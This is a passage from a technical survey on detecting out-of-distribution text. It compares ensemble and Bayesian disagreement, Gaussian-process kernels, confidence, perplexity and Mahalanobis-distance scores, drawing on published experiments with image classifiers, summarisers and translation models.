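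A transformer has one embedding per token, so applying any of this to a transformer requires choosing whether to average the embeddings over the text or use the one at a single position. Most transformers also rescale each token's vector inside every block, which may reduce the differences in vector length that caused the problem with the digits. The effect would then depend on whether one takes the embeddings before or after the rescaling.

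The sign of a score based on hidden layers therefore needs to be checked before use. If unfamiliar inputs have less spread, a detector that flags high spread might have an AUROC of 0.2, and flagging low spread instead would raise it to 0.8. Choosing the right sign takes at least a few examples of unfamiliar text, and the right sign may later change. With Euclidean distance on the digits, training the same network for longer reversed it.

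## Checking whether sampled models will disagree on unfamiliar text

Every disagreement score assumes that models that fit the training data agree on ID inputs and disagree on OOD ones, an assumption D'Angelo and Henning state explicitly. Agreement on ID inputs is nearly automatic, because models that fit the same data have to give similar answers on similar inputs. Disagreement on OOD inputs isn't guaranteed, because the training data contain no such inputs, so any disagreement there has to come from the prior and the architecture.

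D'Angelo and Henning give a simple counterexample in which only two models, $g$ and $h$, are possible, and they disagree on every input. The training outputs come from $g$, and the training inputs all lie in a bounded region. Once the data have ruled out $h$, the posterior puts all its weight on $g$, so the uncertainty is zero both inside and outside that region. For example, $g$ could label a text positive if it contains more praise than complaint, while $h$ always gives the opposite label. A few labeled film reviews would rule out $h$, and a detector would then find no disagreement about a tax form.

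A neural network can represent far more than two functions, so many usually fit the training data. But they must also differ on unfamiliar inputs, and having many of them doesn't ensure that.

### Two Gaussian processes

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network, but for a Gaussian process it takes only a little algebra. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its kernel $k(x, x')$ is the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$, and so determines how much an observation at one input tells us about another. After one noiseless observation at $x_1$, the variance at a new input $x_*$ is:

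$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \frac{k(x_*, x_1)^2}{k(x_1, x_1)}$$

The first term is the variance before the observation, and the second is the amount that the observation removes.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel with length scale 1 is $k = \exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two inputs. The variance is then:

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = 1 - \exp(-d^2)$$

This is zero at the observed input, 0.63 at distance 1 and almost 1 at distance 3. All the remaining functions pass through the observed point and spread apart with distance from it, as the assumption requires.

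Now take a linear kernel without a bias, $k(x, x') = x x'$. The possible functions are straight lines through the origin, $f(x) = wx$. After an observation at $x = 1$:

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = x_*^2 - \frac{x_*^2}{1} = 0$$

One point fixes the slope, so no uncertainty remains even at $x = 1{,}000$. Adding noise to the observation doesn't solve the problem. With a noise variance of 0.02, the predictive variance becomes about $0.02\,x_*^2$, which grows with distance from the origin rather than from the data. It is 2 at $x = 10$ but zero at $x = 0$, where there are no data either.

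With many observations, the variance under an RBF kernel is a constant minus a weighted sum of the kernel values between the new input and the training inputs. D'Angelo and Henning compare this to kernel density estimation, which estimates how common an input is by placing a small bump on every training example and adding up the bumps. Uncertainty is then roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, so there is a mathematical reason to use it for OOD detection with an RBF kernel, but not with a linear kernel.

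### Are ordinary networks more like the first or the second?

A Bayesian neural network with a suitably scaled Gaussian prior on its weights becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide. The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, determines the kernel. D'Angelo and Henning used this correspondence to study exact posteriors without variational approximation.

The main toy dataset has 20 training points in two clusters on a plane. With an RBF kernel, uncertainty was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. With ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, the network learned the task well, but its uncertainty did not follow the data in this way. Another dataset has two concentric rings of points. The RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings, but ReLU networks did not.

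This is partly because doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles the output. The output at $x$ therefore determines the output at $2x$, $3x$ and every other point in the same direction, however far away. Biases weaken this effect, but the kernel still depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, and D'Angelo and Henning found that it did not track distance. The prior variance also differs between inputs, so some unfamiliar inputs start out with less uncertainty than others.

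No real network is infinitely wide, so they also sampled from the posteriors of finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that can come close to the exact posterior. Even at moderate widths, the pattern of uncertainty resembled the infinite case. Two priors of different scales on the same network both fitted one-dimensional data well but gave very different uncertainty away from the data. A better variational approximation wouldn't fix any of this, because it would only match the exact posterior more closely.

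Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge that the experiments in their shorter workshop version, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, cover only low-dimensional problems. The longer paper adds experiments on images, with less discouraging results. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, then tested them on the other digits and on pictures of clothing. The ReLU kernel had an AUROC of 0.88 on the other digits and 0.995 on clothing. The RBF kernel with a length scale of 5 had 0.89 and 0.98.

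The kernel with a theoretical justification had no clear advantage, and the one without it did very well on clothing. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity, since some OOD images were closer to the training images than some test digits were. Their theory shows that disagreement on unfamiliar inputs isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't rule it out. None of these experiments used text or a transformer.

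### Generalising well can mean being confident

A model that has found the right general rule should apply it confidently to new inputs, which makes those inputs harder to detect. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this by fitting two Gaussian processes to noisy samples from a sine wave, one with an RBF kernel and the other with a periodic kernel, which assumes that the function repeats. Beyond the data, the RBF version became uncertain, while the periodic version confidently continued the wave.

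The periodic version also had a lower error on held-out points (0.014 against 0.029) and a higher log evidence (−23.5 against −27.6). Bayesians often choose the model with the higher evidence, which here is the one that is worse at OOD detection.

The model's confident predictions outside the training region are right if the wave continues there and wrong if it stops, and we can't tell from the training data which it does.

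The film-review classifier's confidence on Yelp's business reviews, discussed in the first section, was likewise justified, even though it made those reviews hard to detect. Missing such inputs may be acceptable if the purpose of detection is to catch errors. Under semantic shift, however, the same tendency to generalise could lead the sampled models to agree on a meaningless label.

### More training data leaves less disagreement

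An exact posterior usually narrows as ID data accumulate. We can see how from the Laplace formula in the section on adapters. If each of $N$ examples adds curvature $c$ along some direction in weight space, and $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior, the posterior variance in that direction is:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda + Nc}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, this is 0.09 after 100 examples and 0.001 after 10,000.

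Li and colleagues tested how this affects detection on images. They used a Bayesian linear layer to classify images as aeroplanes, dogs or trucks from the features computed by a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They approximated the layer's posterior with the Laplace method. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, until its performance was close to that of an ordinary layer with a single setting of the weights.

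They also argue that with unlimited ID data, epistemic uncertainty would disappear while OOD inputs would still exist. Measuring epistemic uncertainty perfectly would therefore not solve OOD detection.

But the uncertainty can remain for some inputs. If $c = 0$ in the formula, the variance stays at $1/\lambda$ regardless of how much data is added. Suppose one feature responds only to Cyrillic letters and all the training text is English. The weight on that feature keeps its prior variance, so the sampled models can still disagree about Russian. D'Angelo and Henning also note that disagreement may survive outside the training distribution even in the limit of infinite data. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the features came from a network that had already learned a thousand classes. Photographs of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks probably activate most of those features, which would leave few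 directions in weight space unconstrained.

Narrowing doesn't change the AUROC if it shrinks disagreement by the same factor on every input, because the ranking stays the same. Detection gets worse if disagreement shrinks by a larger factor on OOD inputs than on ID ones, or if it becomes so small that the noise from using only a few samples hides the difference between them.

The posterior may not narrow in practice as much as the formula suggests. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that the classical guarantee that variance falls in proportion to $1/N$ holds only when the data can determine the parameters uniquely. Networks with many redundant weights don't meet this condition.

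In their image experiments, disagreement usually fell as a power of the amount of data, on both ordinary and corrupted images. The rate varied with the method, and with one training procedure disagreement rose. They conclude that datasets are typically not large enough to make epistemic uncertainty negligible.

Rosso and colleagues also fine-tuned Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, with a Laplace posterior over a low-rank adapter. Uncertainty stayed flat for every size of fine-tuning set they tried. They suspect that there was too little fine-tuning data, compared with the pretraining data, to make a difference.

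In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found something similar in language models they trained from scratch to predict single characters. Once the models had seen about 25 bytes of text per parameter, further training data changed how much they disagreed very little. These results on language suggest that narrowing may be slower than the simple formula implies, but neither experiment measures detection.

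### When the samples agree more than the exact posterior would

The problems so far would remain with exact inference. Practical methods add others, because they don't sample from the exact posterior.

As the first section explained, variational inference tends to make the posterior too narrow. A small example shows why this can be worse than getting the scale of the uncertainty wrong. Suppose a model's output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and every training example has $x_2 = -x_1$. The data determine the difference between the two weights well but carry no information about their sum. Let each weight have a variance of 1 under the exact posterior, with a correlation of 0.9 between them.

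The usual variational approximation treats the weights as independent. Minimising the KL divergence then gives each weight a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, which is the variance of one weight when the other is held fixed. The variance of the output for two inputs is:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Exact posterior | Independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: $(1, -1)$ | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Unfamiliar: $(1, 1)$ | 3.8 | 0.38 |

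Under the exact posterior, the unfamiliar input has 19 times the variance of the familiar one. If the weights are treated as independent, the two inputs have the same variance, so a detector can't distinguish them. The example is extreme, but Cinquin's distributions for every weight and the BLoB adapters also assume independent weights.

Ensembles have a different problem, because the size of their disagreement can depend on how the models were initialised rather than on how much they have learned. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) compares an ensemble with the exact posterior in a simple linear setting. Where the training data don't constrain the weights, ordinary training doesn't move them, so each member keeps its random starting values. If these have standard deviation $\alpha$ and the prior has standard deviation $\tau$, the ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$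 times the exact posterior variance. With $\alpha$ a tenth of $\tau$, the ensemble would have only 1% of the correct variance. The factor is the same for every input in this setting, so it wouldn't change the AUROC.

### Less disagreement in larger models

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, studies a further loss of disagreement, which he calls epistemic uncertainty collapse. He starts with ensembles of ensembles, dividing a set of trained models into groups, averaging the predictions within each group, and measuring the mutual information between the groups instead of between individual models.

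Half the classifiers from the first section predict 99/1 and half predict 1/99, which gives a mutual information of 0.92 bits. If we draw many groups of two at random and average the predictions within each group, half the groups contain one model of each kind and predict 50/50. The mutual information between groups drops to 0.46 bits, and with groups of four it is 0.21 bits. The individual models disagree as much as before, but the averaging hides it. As the groups grow, their predictions approach the same average and the disagreement between them approaches zero.

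Kirsch trained 24 classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs and used pictures of house numbers as OOD data. He compared 24 single models with groups of increasing size, up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information fell sharply and the AUROC declined slowly. Kirsch argues that this modest decline in AUROC is large enough to erase the advantage over simple baselines such as plain confidence. Some of the decline may be due to having fewer groups, since two groups give a much noisier estimate of disagreement than 24.

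Few people build ensembles of ensembles, but Kirsch suspects that a group of wide networks behaves like one. Each network's layers add up the contributions of many units, which may amount to averaging many smaller models. Separately trained wide networks would then agree for the same reason that large ensembles do.

To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and varied their width. Ensembles of wider networks disagreed less, as measured by mutual information, on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while their accuracy hardly changed. The AUROC for separating digits from clothing still rose slightly, so the smaller disagreement was no less useful for ranking inputs. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who studied similar networks, found a significant loss of detection performance on CIFAR-10 but not on digits.

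He also tried to recover the hidden disagreement by training ten masks for a single wide network. Each mask keeps some of the weights and removes the rest. The training rewarded masks that gave low error on the digits and differed from one another. The ten resulting sub-models disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks.

Kirsch considers this consistent with his explanation but not proof of it. The support is weak because a procedure that rewards differences between masks is likely to find sub-models that differ. The extra disagreement also did not make the wide network a better detector. The entropy of the sub-models' averaged prediction separated digits from clothing less well than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

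This collapse probably happens because ensembles approximate exact inference poorly. In D'Angelo and Henning's experiments, infinitely wide networks still had some uncertainty under exact inference, so width alone doesn't have to remove it. Ensembles can also lose disagreement on data other than images. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensembles of networks for graph-structured data kept agreeing under covariate shift, even as their errors grew.

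For language models, the decline looks gradual. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared 72 pairs or small groups of public models on recent web text. They measured how far the members' predictions lie from a combined prediction, and mutual information showed similar trends. Within each family of models, disagreement fell roughly as:

$$\text{disagreement} \propto N^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.12 \text{ to } 0.20$$

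Here $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would therefore have 24% to 37% less disagreement, which is a substantial loss, though most of the disagreement would remain.

They also tested models of four sizes on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and formal mathematical proofs. Disagreement was higher on these than on ordinary web text, although it again fell as the models got larger. This is encouraging because the test used real language models and the difference is in the right direction. But these are averages over whole datasets, which don't show how well the score separates individual texts. Disagreement also depends on how hard the next token is to predict, so some of the difference may come from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

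Ensemble members also disagree less when they share more of their training before separating. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues warn that this limits ensembles of adapters and methods that sample around one trained solution. Models produced in either way share almost all of their training.

### Making uncertainty depend on distance

One response is to choose an architecture whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. D'Angelo and Henning show that the kernel of a network with cosine activations is nearly an RBF kernel. In their two-dimensional experiments, the network's uncertainty was much like that of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel.

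Another option is an RBF network, in which each hidden unit responds to how close the input is to a centre $\mu$:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|x - \mu\|^2}{2\sigma_g^2}\right)$$

However, every unit's output is close to zero for an input far from all the centres, so the sampled networks agree again and the most unfamiliar inputs can have low uncertainty. Spreading the centres more widely moves the problem further out.

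One can also keep an ordinary architecture and change the prior on its weights so that the network imitates a chosen Gaussian process. The Ridgelet prior does this, but only within a region of inputs the user specifies beforehand. D'Angelo and Henning compare this to training on OOD examples, since both require anticipating where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

For text, it isn't obvious which distance to use. "The service was good" and "The service was not good" share almost all their words but need opposite sentiment labels, while a sentence and its translation may share none. A Gaussian process on top of a trained network could use distances between the network's features instead of word overlap. But if the earlier layers give an unfamiliar text nearly the same features as a familiar one, the variance will still be low. In the image results, the RBF kernel had no clear advantage over ReLU,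 which suggests that choosing a good distance may matter more than making the uncertainty depend on distance.

### The case for small training sets

The posterior narrows as training data grow, which suggests that Bayesian methods should be most useful when data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) tested this with at most 5,000 training images. It used variational inference with independent weights and drew 500 models from the posterior. For each training set, the table gives the average AUROC over four OOD datasets.

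| Training set | Entropy of an ordinary network | Predictive entropy of the Bayesian network | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 handwritten digits | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

On digits, the Bayesian network was much better than the ordinary one at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Some of this may be because it had learned the task better, with an accuracy of 95% compared with 88%. But the advantage remained with 5,000 digits, when the accuracies were 98% and 97%. The AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing was then 0.94 for the Bayesian network's mutual information and 0.79 for the ordinary network's entropy.

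On photographs, predictive entropy did barely better than the ordinary network, and mutual information did much worse. Both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the Bayesian one centred its prior on them. Raina and Schmah attribute the poor result to the choice of prior. Most language models today are also pretrained, so the photograph experiment is the closer comparison, though it still tested only images.

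The scores with the highest average AUROC are computed from the average of the sampled models' raw outputs and don't measure disagreement. Each is either the largest averaged output or the distance between the averaged outputs and those of training images. The largest averaged output reached an average AUROC of 0.93 on photographs. These experiments therefore support using a Bayesian classifier when training data are scarce, but they don't show that disagreement is the best score to compute from it.

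### Looking for unfamiliar inputs on which the models agree

Testing a detector on a few OOD datasets covers very little of what lies outside the training distribution. D'Angelo and Henning suggest instead generating inputs on which the sampled models agree and checking whether those inputs resemble the training data.

They tried a version of this with the digit classifiers, searching small slices of image space for the points where an infinitely wide ReLU network was least uncertain. Those points barely looked like digits, yet the same kind of network had an AUROC of 0.995 for separating digits from pictures of clothing. It could therefore do very well on a standard benchmark and still be most certain about images unlike its training images.

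The same check on a language model would search for strings of tokens with low mutual information. If it found gibberish, that would show that agreement doesn't imply familiarity. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that it does, because a search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

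## Choosing between disagreement, likelihood and distance in feature space

Sampled models can agree on text that looks nothing like the training data, and sampling them multiplies the computation needed for every input. Many OOD detectors therefore use a single trained model and measure unfamiliarity in another way. The main options are the model's confidence in its answer, the probability of the text, and the distance between the model's internal features for the text and those for the training data.

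These signs can contradict each other. The sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may give a lukewarm film review a probability near 50/50, although the text is ordinary. It may correctly give a glowing review of a novel a 99% probability of being positive, but a language model trained on film reviews would give the text a low probability because words like "chapter" are rare in them. Disagreement instead measures whether other weights that fit the film reviews would give the input a different label.

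### Three scores from a single model

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest probability that a classifier gives to any class:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k\, p(y = k \mid x)$$

Baran and colleagues used plain confidence, the highest class probability, on news headlines. A low value counts as a sign of unfamiliar text. Two variants use the raw outputs, or logits, instead of the probabilities. The maximum logit is the largest one, and the energy score combines all of them by adding up their exponentials. Both variants depend on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes.

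Perplexity measures how improbable a text of $T$ tokens is under a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, however long the text is. An ordinary language model can compute the perplexity of the input, but a translation or summarisation model predicts its output from the input, so its perplexity measures confidence in that output. Output perplexity is therefore closer to MSP than to a measure of how unusual the input is.

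The Mahalanobis distance uses the feature vector $z$ that a network computes for a text, often in its last hidden layer. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as the mean and covariance of these vectors over the training data, it is:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

This is a squared distance, and a deviation counts for less in directions where the training data vary a lot. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A text 10 units from the mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while a text only 5 units away along the second has a squared distance of 25. For a classifier, one usually computes a separate mean for each class and takes the smallest distance.

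The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a second, background Gaussian. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fit the background to a large, general collection of text:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

A text with a distance of 30 from the training data and 28 from the background gets a relative score of 2. A text with distances of 25 and 5 gets 20. The plain distance ranks the first as more unfamiliar, but the relative distance ranks the second higher, because the first is odd by any standard and the second is odd only by the standard of the training data. Since the log-density of a Gaussian is minus half the Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, we also have:

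$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \log\frac{p_0(z)}{p_{\text{ID}}(z)} + \text{constant}$$

So the relative distance compares how probable the features are in general text with how probable they are in the training data.

### When distance and disagreement are the same thing

In one simple case, a Bayesian model's disagreement is just the Mahalanobis distance on another scale. Take a linear regression on fixed features with mean zero, a noise variance of 1 and prior precision $\lambda$. After $N$ training examples, the variance of the prediction across sampled weights is:

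$$z^\top\Big(\lambda I + \sum_{n=1}^{N} z_n z_n^\top\Big)^{-1} z \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\, z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z = \frac{\mathrm{MD}(z)}{N}$$

The approximation holds when $N$ is large and the training features vary in every direction. Disagreement shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the distance, but both rank inputs in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. The distance takes one run to compute, so sampling many sets of weights would then be a slower way to get the same ranking.

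Disagreement matches distance in feature space less closely for a classifier, because its posterior gives less weight to training examples that the model classifies confidently. If the weights in earlier layers are also uncertain, sampled networks can disagree about the features too. But a Bayesian method that samples only the last layer misses unfamiliar text whose features resemble those of the training data, as distance does.

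### Changes of style and new classes

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* gives a reason to expect confidence and perplexity to detect different shifts. The paper assumes that the semantic features $\phi_s$ and background features $\phi_b$ from the first section are independent. By Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

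The background term cancels because it is the same for every label, so an ideal classifier's confidence doesn't change when only the style or domain does. The probability of the text depends on both kinds of feature, so a language model can detect a change of style. But variation in the background can also hide a change in meaning.

Disagreement can depend on words that an ideal classifier would ignore. If "chapter" never appears in the training reviews, for example, the data may leave its weight unconstrained, and sampled classifiers could then disagree about a book review. Pretraining makes this less likely, because a pretrained model may already represent "chapter" much as it represents "scene".

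The paper compares the two scores on 14 pairs of English datasets. The classifier is RoBERTa and the language model is GPT-2. Both have a little over 100 million weights and are fine-tuned on the ID data. In 12 pairs, the domain changes but the task stays much the same. In the other two, the OOD texts belong to classes held out of training. The table gives the AUROC of each score and the classifier's accuracy for a selection of pairs. In MNLI, SNLI and RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

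| ID data | OOD data | Input perplexity | MSP | Accuracy, ID → OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (longer film reviews) | 0.98 | 0.66 | 93.8% → 92.0% |
| SNLI | MNLI | 0.97 | 0.76 | 90.1% → 77.9% |
| MNLI | SNLI | 0.76 | 0.56 | 84.8% → 80.4% |
| MNLI | RTE | 0.68 | 0.77 | 84.8% → 76.5% |
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | 0.60 | 0.79 | – |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other Wikipedia categories | 0.75 | 0.89 | – |

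Perplexity was the better detector for 11 of the 12 domain changes, and MSP was better in both tests with new classes. The result for new classes rests on only two pairs, in which the familiar and unfamiliar texts came from the same source and probably read alike. MSP was often close to chance when the classifier stayed accurate, as the classifier did on Yelp's business reviews in the first section. Perplexity separated those reviews from SST-2 with an AUROC of 0.99, but a detector that used it would have rejected reviews that the classifier handled well.

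A larger RoBERTa, with 355 million weights, narrowed the gap between the two scores when the classifier was trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp. The paper suggests that the larger model also represents some background features, so the clean split in the formula may hold less well as classifiers grow.

Both scores did badly on most of the eight challenge datasets, which contain examples written or altered to exploit known weaknesses of a model. On film reviews that people had edited just enough to reverse their sentiment, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.54 and MSP had 0.64. HANS consists of sentence pairs built from templates, in which the two sentences share most of their words but the second doesn't follow from the first. The templates made these pairs easy to detect with perplexity (0.98), but MSP got only 0.55 because the classifier had learned to treat shared words as a sign that the second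 sentence follows.

Perplexity can also fail to flag repetitive text. One dataset adds "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each MNLI pair, which any reader would find strange. Language models give repeated phrases a high probability, so the altered texts scored as more familiar than the originals, and the AUROC was 0.20. The AUROC was 0.045 on pairs in which one word had been replaced with its opposite. Reversing the score would work on these two datasets but fail on HANS. Someone could get past a perplexity filter by repeating a phrase.

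### What feature distance adds for generated text

Ren and colleagues tested detection with a summariser, PEGASUS, which they fine-tuned on BBC news articles. The OOD texts ranged from other publishers' news to online chats. For the distance scores, they averaged the final-layer vectors over all the tokens of the input, or over those of the generated summary. The AUROCs were:

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Chats |
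|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Output perplexity averaged over ten dropout runs | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Relative distance of the input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Relative distance of the output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

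The distributions of perplexity overlapped heavily, and the summariser's perplexity was on average lower for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for BBC articles, the kind it was trained on. For CNN articles it often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted". Each token of a stock sentence like this is easy to predict, which may explain some of the low perplexity, though Ren and colleagues don't test this.

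Monte Carlo dropout improved on plain perplexity for every dataset, but it took ten times the computation and was still no better than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles. However, the dropout score is an average and, like Xiao and colleagues' sequence probability, doesn't measure disagreement. A measure that does, such as BLEUVar, might have done better or worse.

Unlike the other scores in the table, the relative distance drew on examples of other text, because its background Gaussian was fitted to C4, a large corpus of English web text. Ren and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell the features of BBC articles from those of C4 texts. With input features, the classifier's AUROC on the CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.997, compared with 0.651 for the plain distance. General text is easy to get, so using it is a practical advantage, but it makes the comparison with perplexity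 less even.

On an English-to-French translation model, output perplexity had an AUROC of at most 0.66 on each of nine test sets, and below 0.40 on four of them. The relative distance of the input scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight of the sets and 0.39 on the ninth, which was legal text. The legal texts shared more words with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated them better than its own held-out data, with a BLEU of 53.8 against 41.8, so there was little reason to reject them even though they were OOD by source.

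Distance was much worse than perplexity at telling good summaries from bad ones within a familiar domain. On BBC articles, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.05 for the relative distance of the output and 0.26 for perplexity. When the researchers pooled BBC articles with three unfamiliar datasets, distance did better than perplexity (0.39 against 0.30), and adding the percentile ranks of the two scores gave 0.42. Distance mostly reflects a text's domain, which helps in the pooled data because some domains get worse summaries than others. Perplexity is more informative about individual summaries, although its correlation with the ratings fell to 0.07 on chats.

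Ren and colleagues suggest that perplexity reflects aleatoric uncertainty and distance reflects epistemic uncertainty. The regression example above partly supports the claim about distance. But a text can lie far from the training data without leaving any doubt about the answer, as the book review does.

### One Gaussian for many kinds of text

A single Gaussian can describe the training features poorly. Suppose they form two equally sized clusters along one dimension, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 9.25. A training text at 3 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.97, while an unfamiliar text at 0, where there are no training data, has a distance of zero. Classifiers mostly avoid this problem by using one mean per class, but a translation model has no classes for grouping its inputs.

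Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) raise this objection in *RAINPROOF* and support it with plots of a translation model's features, which form several clusters. But the Mahalanobis distance often worked anyway in their experiments. It averaged an AUROC of 0.92 when translation models received text in a different language, 0.78 when the domain changed, and 0.84 when a booking chatbot received other kinds of conversation. The best of their new scores reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.86. So the clusters are a reason to check the distance on real examples, and perhaps to use several Gaussians.

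Their scores need only the probabilities for each output token. The simplest measures how far each prediction $p_l$ is from the uniform distribution $u$ over the vocabulary $V$, and averages this over the $L$ output tokens:

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_\alpha(p_l \,\|\, u) = \log |V| - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} H_\alpha(p_l)$$

$D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, which generalises the KL divergence, and $H_\alpha$ is the matching generalisation of entropy. A small $\alpha$ gives more weight to improbable tokens. The other version compares the average prediction for a text with the average prediction for each of a set of familiar texts and takes the smallest divergence.

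The paper recommends flagging texts with a high value of the first score, which by this formula are the ones where the model is most confident. This is the opposite of the usual rule for MSP. Flagging high scores could work for a translation model that copies unfamiliar text, as the Spanish-to-English model did when it returned the Catalan for "This bread is very delicious" unchanged. It would fail for a model that becomes less confident on unfamiliar text, so anyone using this score should check whether their model copies such text or becomes less confident.

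Darrin and colleagues also measured the quality of the translations that each detector let through, with thresholds set to reject about 20% of familiar texts. Under a change of domain, the Mahalanobis distance rejected 63% of the unfamiliar texts, but the average BLEU of everything it kept fell from 46.2 to 45.4. The likelihood of the output rejected only 24% of the unfamiliar texts but raised the average to 50.9. The Mahalanobis distance was better at detecting unfamiliar texts but worse at filtering out poor translations, because the translation models did almost as well on the new domains (BLEU 43.3) as on the familiar one (46.9).

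Finally, they asked BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that follows instructions, to translate into English, with German as the unfamiliar language. Every score did much worse than on the specialised translators, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.71. BLOOMZ's developers didn't include German among its training languages, but a huge web corpus can contain some anyway, so it isn't clear how unfamiliar German was to the model.

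### Variational inference without random weights

Zhan, Liu and Wu (2024), in *VI-OOD*, use variational inference to improve the features that a distance score relies on. Their model has fixed weights and a random hidden variable $z$ for each text. Ordinary fine-tuning maximises only the probability of the label given the text, while this method maximises a lower bound on the probability of both together:

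$$\log p(x, y) \geq \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid z) + \log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term trains the classifier. The second pushes $z$ to keep enough information to reconstruct the text, including details that don't affect the label. The KL term is the usual penalty for distance from the prior. In practice, the model reconstructs a weighted mixture of the transformer's hidden layers instead of the words.

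The reason for using all the layers comes from a test on RoBERTa, which was fine-tuned on film reviews and then given newsgroup posts as OOD data. Four standard scores worked best on layers 9 to 13 of the 24 and worse on the last. Fine-tuning for sentiment seems to remove information from the final layer that would help recognise a newsgroup post.

At test time, Zhan and colleagues draw a single $z$ and compute an ordinary score from it, such as MSP or the Mahalanobis distance. They don't measure disagreement between repeated draws, which would raise the same doubt as Ruffenach's random hidden units because every draw would use the same weights.

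With RoBERTa, the method raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance over four ID datasets from 0.988 to 0.996 and cut the FPR@95 from 6.2% to 1.3%. These tests were easy because most of the OOD texts came from quite different tasks. The gain was much larger on Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on film reviews, where the ordinary Mahalanobis distance scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, and the new features raised it to 0.95. A distance that is almost perfect on one transformer can therefore fail on another. Cosine distance on the same Llama model rose from 0.89 to 0.96.

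### Are all these scores measuring the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue that better features and formulas can't solve the basic problem, which is that neither confidence nor distance is the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Confidence measures how sure the model is about which familiar label to choose, and distance measures how unusual the features are. When the researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs were almost the same as those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54.

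They estimate the size of this problem with an oracle, a linear classifier trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using their features. Unlike a real detector, the oracle gets labelled examples of the kind of unfamiliar images it will be tested on, so its errors suggest how much information the features lack. The networks were trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the unfamiliar images came from other classes, often similar to the ones in training. Even with the largest network's features, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95.

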